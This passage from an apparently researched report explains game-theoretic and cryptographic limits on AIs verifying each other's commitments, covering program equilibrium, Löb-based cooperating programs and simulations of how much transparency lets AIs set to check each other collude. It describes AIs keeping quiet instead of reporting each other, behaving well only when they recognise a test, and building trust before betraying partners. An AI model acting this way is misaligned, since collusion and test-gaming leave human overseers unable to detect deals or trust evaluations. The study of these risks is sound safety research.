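Ten checks catch wrong work 99.9% of the time if half of it is wrong, but less than 10% of the time if 1% is wrong. Even 105 checks miss that 1% about a third of the time. These odds may be acceptable to a customer who suspects a company of secretly using a cheaper model, since that would make nearly all the work wrong. But an AI could betray a partner by changing one word of an agreement. Song's default settings guarantee detection only when at least half the computation or half the words break the rules, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output.

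AIs might also break the cryptography itself. In December 2026, American security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency did not specify which systems the discoveries affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), so there is no particular reason to think that they undermine attestation or proofs about models. Still, AIs that rely on such methods would have to trust that no other AI had secretly found a flaw in them.

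### What a perfect proof would leave open

A proof about one model shows nothing about the other models its owner runs. An AI could prove that it will never attack, then leave the attack to another AI, perhaps one that stays offline until some event activates it. To rule this out, the other side would have to inspect every computer that could run such an AI, and countries have often refused much less intrusive inspections.

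A proof also gives little assurance about how the AI will behave in the future. The owner could retrain the AI the next day, or give it new instructions that made the same weights behave differently. Song's design commits the owner to the hidden instructions as well as the weights, so a checker that asked for a new proof could detect either change. But the design wouldn't prevent the change, and a betrayal might take only one action for which nobody asked the AI for a proof.

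A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggested that an AI could get around this by committing in advance to let a particular neural network make a decision, for instance through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The other side would then need to verify only that network, however the AI changed later. This could work for decisions that a computer can carry out by itself, such as releasing a payment, but it wouldn't stop the AI from using its own drones to attack.

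A proof also wouldn't show how the network will behave. It could establish that the network now negotiating is the same one that behaved well in a test, but the network may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Without a way to interpret the network, the checker couldn't tell whether that had happened.

### Trust without interpretability tools

AIs might be able to trust each other without solving these problems. Two AIs running the same weights could each predict the other by considering what it would do in the other's place, and in some games two programs can cooperate while knowing very little about each other. Copies would still have to show that they were copies and allow for any differences in their instructions, so a proof of identity could be more useful to them than an interpretability tool.

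Trust could also spread from one AI to another. In an example from *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, A trusts B because they share many modules, and B trusts C because they have a history together. A and C have no direct reason to trust each other, but they can verify their agreements through B. This depends on B being honest and a good judge, and a long chain would give a deceptive AI more points at which to enter.

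Several AIs of similar ability could instead build a much more powerful arbitrator to check their commitments. It would ideally have no goals of its own, and none of the AIs could easily bias it while the rest were watching. But it would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the AIs it judged, and might use more resources than their agreements were worth. If even much stronger AIs find networks hard to read, the arbitrator would also have to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as an AI's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

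Relying on reputation takes fewer resources, but it could fail when AIs most need it. An AI that planned to betray its partners once the stakes were high enough would keep its promises until then. A commenter replied that if small acts of honesty are weak evidence, fewer deceptive AIs will bother with them, which makes those acts better evidence again. The parties could also train a new AI for a single negotiation while the other side watches the training. But they would still need someone to carry out the agreement, probably a more capable AI whose training nobody had watched.

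Most of these methods need the other side's help, which makes them better suited to deals than to threats. The target of a threat has little reason to take part in a demanding process that would only prove the threat is real. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares this with human law, under which a kidnapper can hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they need no cooperation from the target, although the target does have to know about them. The Soviet Union apparently built one that could retaliate for a nuclear attack with very little human involvement. But such devices are too crude for complicated agreements and can go off by mistake.

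Proofs of identity that take seconds to check could weaken this protection against threats. A target might refuse to spend weeks inspecting an AI that was threatening it, but it would find such quick proofs harder to avoid. The target would still need a way to work out what the identified AI had committed to do.

### Whether AIs would build the tools anyway

AIs that wanted to make agreements would have a reason to become easier to read. They might discover principles of intelligence that human researchers have missed and use them to design simpler successors, though a simple design might not be easy to read. The same task can also have many equally good solutions, some of which may be easy to understand, but this is better supported for narrow tasks, such as analysing a dataset, than for general intelligence. A readable AI that was slower or less capable might also lose out to its rivals.

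*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* predicts that if AIs did redesign themselves in this way, only the successors of the first advanced AIs would be able to make strong commitments. But AIs could start from existing tools, such as the training code from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and FlashProve's programs for producing and checking proofs, which Anthropic has also released. AIs already help with the research. For example, a Claude agent helped choose which neurons to study in Shone and Dunlap's work.

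If AIs would eventually develop interpretability tools themselves, stopping human research would only delay their ability to read one another. During the delay, AIs would be powerful but unable to prove much to one another. This could keep them from forming a coalition, but also from settling a dispute peacefully. People would meanwhile have less chance of finding out what those AIs wanted, and might have to ask the AIs themselves to build the tools for reading them.

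## What game theory proves about programs that read each other's code

The arguments so far depend on what AIs would do if they could read one another. Game theorists and logicians have proved some results about this for short computer programs, which are much easier to read than trained networks. The proofs show what is possible when agents can read each other perfectly, but they can't predict how language models would behave.

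### Programs that recognise their own copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the text of the other before it picks the move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player would gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. In symbols, let $u_1(P,Q)$ be player 1's payoff when player 1 submits $P$ and player 2 submits $Q$. Player 1 has no reason to switch if

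$$u_1(P,Q) \ge u_1(P',Q)$$

for every program $P'$, and the same must hold for player 2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each player therefore gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

CliqueBot is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who switched to any other program would get at most 0, because the other player's CliqueBot would defect, so neither player gains by switching. They can sustain cooperation this way even if they meet only once and have no contract or reputation to protect. To defect, a player has to submit a different program, and the other player's CliqueBot detects the difference before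 it moves.

CliqueBot also defects against programs that do the same thing as it does but are written differently. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy would end the cooperation, as would writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. Two companies that each wrote their own CliqueBot would almost certainly get 0. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to trust, but it still couldn't evaluate a program that wasn't on the list.

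Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can't score above 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium of the original game, programs that always make those moves are a program equilibrium.

### Programs that look for a proof

A better program would base its choice on what the other program does rather than how its code is written. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

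A proof here is a list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The axioms are usually those of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers. DupocBot tries every text of up to $k$ characters and checks whether it is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

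The limit $k$ can change the outcome. Against a program that always cooperates, a DupocBot with a limit of ten characters would defect, because that isn't enough to write out a proof that the other program cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, think a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty to prove a fact this simple.

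DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates. As long as its axioms don't lead to false conclusions, no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, which would give it −1.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough. This result is harder to predict, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

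### How the proof escapes the circle

The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns what a proof system, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove about its own proofs. Anyone who trusts the system will agree that if a statement $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true. But by the theorem, the system itself can prove this about $S$ only if it can also prove $S$. For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", because it could then prove that 0 = 1.

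Call the two DupocBots A and B, and let $S$ be the statement that both cooperate. Leaving aside the limit on length for now, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof. This gives A a proof that B cooperates, so A cooperates. It also gives B a proof that A cooperates, so B cooperates. $S$ is therefore true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the text of the two programs, so the proof system can follow the same reasoning. It can therefore prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true".
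3. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove $S$.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Step 1 shows what would happen if a proof of $S$ existed, without assuming that one does. The same argument can't show that both programs defect, because a DupocBot doesn't act on a proof of defection. It defects only if it can't find a proof of cooperation.

In symbols, $\vdash S$ means that the system proves $S$, and $\Box S$ is the statement, written in the system's own language, that $S$ has a proof. An arrow means "if … then" and $\land$ means "and". Let $a$ be "A cooperates" and $b$ be "B cooperates". Barasz and colleagues give this version of the proof:

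1. $\vdash \Box b \to a$ and $\vdash \Box a \to b$, from the definition of the programs.
2. $\vdash (\Box a \land \Box b) \to (a \land b)$, from line 1.
3. $\vdash \Box(a \land b) \to (\Box a \land \Box b)$, because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. $\vdash \Box(a \land b) \to (a \land b)$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\vdash a \land b$, from line 4 and Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem itself relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let $\Psi$ be "If this sentence has a proof, then $S$ is true", which logicians know how to express in arithmetic. Suppose that $\Psi$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that $\Psi$ has one. Combining this with $\Psi$ gives a proof of $S$. If the system also knows that a proof of $S$ would make $S$ true, as it does for the two DupocBots, it can conclude that $S$ is true whenever $\Psi$ has a proof. But that is exactly what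 $\Psi$ states, so the system has just proved $\Psi$, and $S$ follows. In symbols:

1. $\vdash \Box\Psi \to \Box S$, because a proof of $\Psi$ would lead to a proof of $S$.
2. $\vdash \Box\Psi \to S$, from line 1 and the assumption that $\vdash \Box S \to S$.
3. $\vdash \Psi$, because line 2 is what $\Psi$ states.
4. $\vdash \Box\Psi$, because the system can check its proof of $\Psi$.
5. $\vdash S$, from lines 2 and 4.

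Barasz and colleagues credit the result about two such programs to Vladimir Slepnev. Their version of DupocBot, which they call FairBot, can search through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run it. Critch proved that the argument still works if each program searches only proofs of up to $k$ characters, provided that $k$ is large enough. Raising the limit makes the necessary proof slightly longer, because the proof has to include $k$. But even a limit of a billion takes only ten digits to write, so the limit grows much faster than the length of the proof.

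Nobody has worked out how large $k$ has to be in practice, and Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety*. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order to find a proof would take far too long. Critch and colleagues reply that programs could try the most promising proof first, and that two DupocBots that began with the right one would finish in a fraction of a second. Programs by different authors would need a more flexible search, and Critch and colleagues left open how different the programs could be before this stopped working.

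The proofs don't require certainty about the other program's move. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability $q$. When two of these programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least $2q-1$, which is 80% when $q$ is 90%.

### Programs that run each other

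A program could avoid proofs by running the other program and copying its move. But if both programs did this, they would keep running each other and never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move.

Suppose two such programs meet and $\epsilon$ is 5%. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain lasts 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies the move, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and both players get 2. If one player instead submitted a program that always defects, the other program would cooperate only 5% of the time, and the defecting player would earn an average of $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$.

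A rival might also cooperate some of the time. If it does so with probability $p$, the simulating program cooperates with probability $\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p$. Since cooperation gives the other player 3 and costs 1, the rival's average payoff is

$$3\,[\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p] - p = 3\epsilon + (2-3\epsilon)p.$$

This rises with $p$ as long as $\epsilon$ is below two thirds, so the rival does best by always cooperating. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit for a game in which every payoff is one point higher. Within that limit, a smaller $\epsilon$ leaves less for a defector to gain but makes the chain longer:

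| Chance of cooperating outright | Average length of the chain | Average payoff of a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.03 |

The chain resembles a repeated game. The last program to start makes the first move, with no earlier move to see, and each earlier program responds to the move it has just seen. Oesterheld proved that strategies for repeated games correspond to programs of this kind. The program that copies its rival is a version of tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then repeating the other player's last move.

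With more than two players, the simulations may never end. With three, each program would have to run two others. If $\epsilon$ were 5%, each run would start 1.9 more on average, and the simulations would have only about a 5% chance of ever ending. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) presents programs that reach a much wider range of equilibria. It also proves that programs of this type need a shared source of randomness, such as a list of coin tosses they can all see, to reach every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's programs can.

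Running a program takes less understanding than proving a theorem about it, so an AI that had another AI's weights could come closer to Oesterheld's method, which simulates the other program, than to DupocBot's, which looks for a proof about it. But the simulated AI might behave differently if it recognised that it was in a simulation, which is a risk in any test on a copy.

### Which programs get along

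Some programs that cooperate with copies of themselves also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves this for DupocBot and the simulating program. The simulating program sometimes cooperates outright and otherwise copies DupocBot's move, so DupocBot is in much the same position as if it faced a copy of itself. Both programs also cooperate with CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the three.

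Against a program that always cooperates, DupocBot cooperates and gets 2, though it could safely defect and get 3. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, fixes this by also requiring, before it cooperates, a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. In their setting, where searches have no limit, PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

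The simulating program cooperates with a constant defector $\epsilon$ of the time, so PrudentBot can cooperate with it only if this test tolerates that much cooperation. If $\epsilon$ is 5%, PrudentBot can't require more than a 95% chance of defection. Even a program that always rewards cooperation could fail a slightly stricter test.

### A friendlier program that does worse

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks for a proof that the other program will defect, and cooperates if it can't find one. It never defects against a program that cooperates, because it defects only when it has proved that the other will. Most people would probably expect two CupodBots to be more likely to cooperate with each other than two DupocBots.

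Critch and colleagues proved that two CupodBots defect against each other when $k$ is large. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between human institutions. Two organisations might cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they opened their records to each other, each might conclude that the other was about to defect, and both predictions would come true. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to consider first adopting DupocBot's approach, which is to cooperate once they know the other side will. Similarly, the effect of better tools for reading AIs could depend on what the AIs do when they learn nothing useful about each other.

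Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they guessed that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. The programs look like mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. If they were exact mirror images, they would make opposite moves. DupocBot could not be the one to cooperate, because it would then get −1, so it would have to defect. This argument falls short of a proof because the two moves might not be interchangeable inside the proof system. A statement about cooperating could have a shorter proof than the same statement about defecting, so only one of the proofs might fit within the length limit.

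Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a proof system that treats the two moves alike. It represents them by the numbers 0 and 1 without settling which is which. Swapping the two names throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of exactly the same length. In this system, DupocBot does defect against CupodBot, and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit $k$. For large $k$, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

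| | Player 2 submits DupocBot | Player 2 submits CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **Player 1 submits CupodBot** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A player choosing between these two programs scores three points more with DupocBot, the tougher of the two, whatever the other player submits. Each player's selfish choice therefore leads to stable mutual cooperation, whereas in the original game it led to mutual defection.

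### What the computer-checked proofs settled

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an earlier example involving DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but for large $k$ it defects against every program.

This happens because a statement of the form "if I cooperate, you will defect" counts as true whenever "I cooperate" is false. If DIMCID could prove that it will defect, it could therefore prove the statement it is looking for, which would make it defect. Its defection is another self-fulfilling prediction, so by Löb's theorem a proof of it exists. This argument holds whatever the other program does, so an AI designed to defect only in self-defence could defect against everyone because its designer phrased the condition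 badly.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the project's approximately 159,000 lines. Lean would reject a faulty step, so readers don't have to trust the models, but they still have to check that the ten definitions underlying the results mean what they should.

Some pairings remain unsettled, even with perfect access to the code. DupocBot can fail to prove that another program will cooperate if that program cooperates only because its own search for a proof has failed. Consider a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot, the search fails and the program cooperates. But to prove this cooperation, DupocBot must prove within its own limit that the other program's search will fail,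 and that proof may be longer than any proof the search considered.

Duclaux and colleagues trace such cases to the open question in logic of how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no short proof of a contradiction. The answer also matters for PrudentBot. The team built a version with a limited search, which Critch and colleagues had asked for, but two copies cooperate only if the necessary proofs fit within the limit. Otherwise both defect, even though each would have cooperated if it could have verified what the other would do.

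### Almost any deal can be an equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that readable programs can sustain. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved how many others there are. Their theorem covers every game with two players and a finite number of moves. It considers all the average payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their moves, including by tossing coins. Of these, it keeps the ones that give each player $i$ at least

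$$v_i = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}),$$

which is what $i$ would get from its best response if the other player tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. Here $\sigma_i$ is player $i$'s strategy, which may be random, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other player's. All the payoffs that remain are possible in equilibrium when players can choose suitable commitment devices.

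A commitment device doesn't have to be a computer program. Kalai and colleagues give the example of lawyers hired by a divorcing couple. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive with everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither would gain by switching to a tough one. The devices are also voluntary, meaning that a player can play the original game without committing and without revealing their move to the other player's device.

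Careless commitments can contradict one another. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each device respond to the other device itself rather than to the move it makes. Tennenholtz's programs do the same when they compare texts.

The coin tosses matter in games where the players can't both have what they want. In one example from Kalai and colleagues, two players can each fight or give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, each gets 0. With a shared coin toss to decide who gives way, both would expect 5. If they randomised separately, they would sometimes both fight or both give way, and the most they could both expect would be 3.125. The players don't need a third party to toss the coin. Each device can include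 a choice of heads or tails, with one player fighting if the choices match and the other fighting if they differ. As long as at least one player chooses at random, each is equally likely to be the one who fights.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 0 by defecting, so the theorem allows any deal that gives each player 0 or more. Some of these deals are very unequal:

| How often A cooperates | How often B cooperates | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
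|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 2 | 2 |
| Half the time | Always | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A third of the time | Always | 8/3 | 0 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Never | Never | 0 | 0 |

Suppose A's program enforces the deal in the third row. It cooperates one third of the time if B's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise it always defects. B then gets $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 1 = 0$ by accepting, and can't get more by refusing. A gets $3 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{8}{3}$, which is more than it would get from full cooperation. If A cooperated slightly more often, B would do better by accepting than by refusing.

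B can do the same. If both players submit programs that defect unless the other program accepts such a deal, neither condition is met, so both programs defect and both players get 0. These are incompatible commitments like the ones Kokotajlo and others fear, and perfect reading does not prevent them, because each program was fixed before it could read the other.

An illustration shows how much this could cost. Suppose that each player considers only two programs. A demanding program cooperates 40% of the time with an accommodating one and defects against another demanding one. An accommodating program always cooperates with both types. The payoffs, again with A's first, are:

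| | B is demanding | B is accommodating |
|---|---|---|
| **A is demanding** | 0, 0 | 2.6, 0.2 |
| **A is accommodating** | 0.2, 2.6 | 2, 2 |

A player who thinks the other is accommodating with probability $q$ expects $2.6q$ from being demanding and $2q + 0.2(1-q)$ from being accommodating. Being demanding is better if $q$ is above 25%. If the players have no way to decide who should yield, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to be accommodating a quarter of the time. Both would then be demanding in 56% of encounters, and each would get 0.65 on average. That is better than the 0 they would get if they couldn't read each other, but much less than the 2 each would get if both were accommodating.

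A player could stay out of this contest by submitting DupocBot, which won't accept the unequal deal because it won't cooperate with a program that might defect. But it would still get 0 against a demanding program. It does well only if the other player chooses a program that cooperates with it, either because they expect DupocBot or for some other reason.

This theorem, like the one on conditional disclosure, includes only the players' own payoffs. AIs that people have set to check each other could therefore use readable code to enforce collusion. Levine warns that humans might be unable to detect such deals, let alone make equally binding ones themselves.

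Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which deal the players reach. The Prisoner's Dilemma makes agreement look easier than it often is, because full cooperation is an obvious choice that treats both players alike. In the earlier dispute over fuel, each AI could submit a program that accepts only the split that is fair by its own definition. The AIs could then understand each other's programs perfectly and still reach no deal.

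## How much two programs must know about each other to cooperate

The proofs about programs that read each other's code assume perfect reading, but real AIs will usually know less about each other. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much they need to know. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, a player gains 1 by defecting but loses, on average, 3 times any resulting drop in the other player's probability of cooperating. Cooperating is therefore better if that drop would be more than 1/3.

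*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) developed a theory of players who believe that changing their own strategy might change what others do. In the model of *Translucent Players* (2016), players intend to cooperate, and if one decides to defect, there is some chance that another notices and defects too. With the payoffs above, a chance of one in three would be enough to deter defection. However, the model doesn't explain why players intend to cooperate or how anyone would notice a change of plan. Duclaux and colleagues studied both questions by simulating programs that get only hints about each other.

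### Programs that have to guess whom they face

The simulations model AIs that people set to check each other, for instance in a debate. As before, mutual cooperation stands for collusion, in which both AIs keep quiet although each is tempted to report the other. The model doesn't cover AIs that gain nothing from reporting, which could collude without knowing anything about each other.

Each program receives a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief lists the programs it might be facing and the probability of each. The program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it knew it was facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level called caution. Suppose DupocBot's belief gives 50% to another DupocBot, 30% to a program that always cooperates and 20% to one that always defects. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 80%. It cooperates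 if caution is 80% but defects if caution is 90%. With caution at 80%, DupocBot is no longer safe from exploitation, because its opponent might be the program that always defects.

The players choose from eight programs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot |
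| OBot | If the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | If it can prove that the opponent will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Unless it can prove that the opponent will defect |

### Which programs spread when they can read everything

When each program knows exactly which program it faces, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2. The second contains a single equilibrium, in which the players choose at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. Both cooperate 61% of the time, and each gets 1.5 on average. In the third, both always defect. DupocBot is essential to the first group, since both players choose it at least one-ninth of the time in every equilibrium there.

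To see which equilibrium a population of programs would reach, Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more become more common. If program $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and earns $f_i$ on average against randomly chosen opponents, its share changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}),$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average for the whole population. For example, suppose a population has equal numbers of CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot. CooperateBot and DefectBot both earn 1 on average, and DupocBot earns 4/3 because it cooperates with the cooperators without letting DefectBot exploit it. DupocBot therefore spreads. DefectBot then has fewer CooperateBots to exploit, and it dies out.

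All 1,000 simulations started from random mixtures of the eight programs and ended in full cooperation. In 955, the final population contained CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, which all cooperate with one another. In 8, only DupocBot was left. Without DupocBot, the other two would be vulnerable, since DefectBot can exploit CooperateBot and OBot can exploit TitForTatBot.

Replicator dynamics can spread only programs already present, and every starting population contained some DupocBots. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about whether AIs would come up with such a program. The results depend less on which other programs are included. When the team added a program that defects only against DupocBot and another that defects only against CupodBot, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation.

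### How much transparency is enough

For partial transparency, the team used two kinds of signal. With behavioural signals, two programs are hard to tell apart if they make the same moves against most of the eight programs. With syntactic signals, they are hard to tell apart if a few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. Either way, the belief gives the most weight to programs that resemble the real opponent. If the opponent is $j$, and $d(j,\ell)$ is the distance between $j$ and program $\ell$, the belief gives $\ell$ a probability proportional to

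$$e^{-d(j,\ell)/T}.$$

A higher $T$ blurs the signal.

Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 gives about as much information as one and a half such questions. That leaves about as much uncertainty as there would be with three equally likely programs.

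At each caution level, full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at a particular level of transparency and stays one at every higher level:

| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural signals | Transparency needed, syntactic signals | Equally likely programs left at the behavioural threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
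| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Less cautious programs can thus collude with very little information about each other. At a caution of 0.5, a signal that rules out the equivalent of two programs out of eight is enough, while programs that require certainty need full transparency.

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation is an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above the threshold, but no population ended there. The change is probably abrupt because each program either cooperates or defects depending on whether a total reaches the caution level, so a slightly clearer signal can reverse its decision. A population of AIs with different levels of caution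 might change more gradually.

The thresholds also depend on what the signal is about. Collusion requires less transparency with syntactic signals than with behavioural ones when caution is low, but more when caution is 0.8 or 0.9. So even in this small model, no single threshold for collusion applies in every case.

### Cycles and an unsolved problem

Below the thresholds, populations normally end in mutual defection, but there are exceptions with behavioural signals. At a caution of 0.7 and a transparency of 0.03, populations never settle. CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot keep replacing one another as the most common program, and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. The same happens at a caution of 0.8 when transparency is between 0.13 and 0.15, and at 0.9 when it is between 0.34 and 0.37. Some collusion is therefore possible with much less information than full collusion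 requires.

A more serious exception depends on the open question about proof length. DBot and EBot cooperate with DupocBot, but DupocBot cooperates with them only if a short enough proof exists.

The results so far assume that it doesn't. If it does, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency, and the others were still defecting when the simulations ended. Under partial transparency, however, there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, as transparency increases, full cooperation becomes possible in some low ranges, then impossible, then possible again, so AIs kept just below a threshold might still be able to collude.

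### Information that doesn't help

A signal can carry plenty of information and still be useless for cooperation. Suppose each AI learns which of eight companies built the other, but every company offers both a loyal and a treacherous version. Knowing the company is equivalent to having the answers to three yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't reveal whether the other AI is loyal.

A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, transparency doesn't change the possible equilibrium outcomes of the original game, provided the players don't choose their programs at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still defect.

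If two programs cooperate and one player swaps its program for a lookalike that defects, the opponent receives the same signal as before and still cooperates. The player who swapped gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can deviate undetected. That player will defect, so the other's best response is to defect too. Two AIs that are each tempted to report the other therefore can't rely on mutual silence if only one of them is readable.

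Testing an AI from the outside may leave some cheating undetectable. If others see only how it answers certain test questions, its owner could replace it with a version that gives the same answers but behaves differently everywhere else. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can deter cheating only if the AI can't tell them from the real situation. Interpretability tools could make cheating detectable if they could distinguish an AI that will keep a promise from one that only behaves well in tests, even if they explained nothing else about the AI.

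### Cooperating because of similarity

An AI might also cooperate after learning only how similar another AI is to itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied programs that see a single number measuring how much they differ. In the simplest version, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

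If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate, and each player gets 2. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so its program cooperates 80% of the time and the other cooperates 90% of the time. The player now gets $3 \times 0.9 - 0.8 = 1.9$ on average, which is less than it would have got by keeping its threshold at 1.

Making the noise ten times larger wouldn't prevent cooperation, because the players could raise their thresholds to match. Full cooperation does require the noise to have an upper limit. A blurrier signal can end cooperation in the simulations because caution is fixed there, whereas these players choose their own thresholds. AIs that could adjust their caution might collude with less information than the simulations suggest, although a less cautious AI would also be easier to exploit.

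Faking is a bigger problem than noise. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who can sometimes make the difference between them appear to be zero. If this works with probability $f$, a player that always defects gets $3f$ on average when the other uses a threshold of 1. When $f$ is above two thirds, this is more than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A player that could always fake similarity could deviate without being detected.

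Oesterheld and colleagues also trained small neural networks to play a more complicated version of the game. When each network learned only to do as well as possible against the other, all 26 runs ended in mutual defection or close to it. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, then trained the networks against each other. The networks partly cooperated in 26 of these runs, and across all 28 they averaged slightly more than half of the possible gain from full cooperation. So cooperation may be an equilibrium even though ordinary training doesn't lead to it.

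### What carries over to language models

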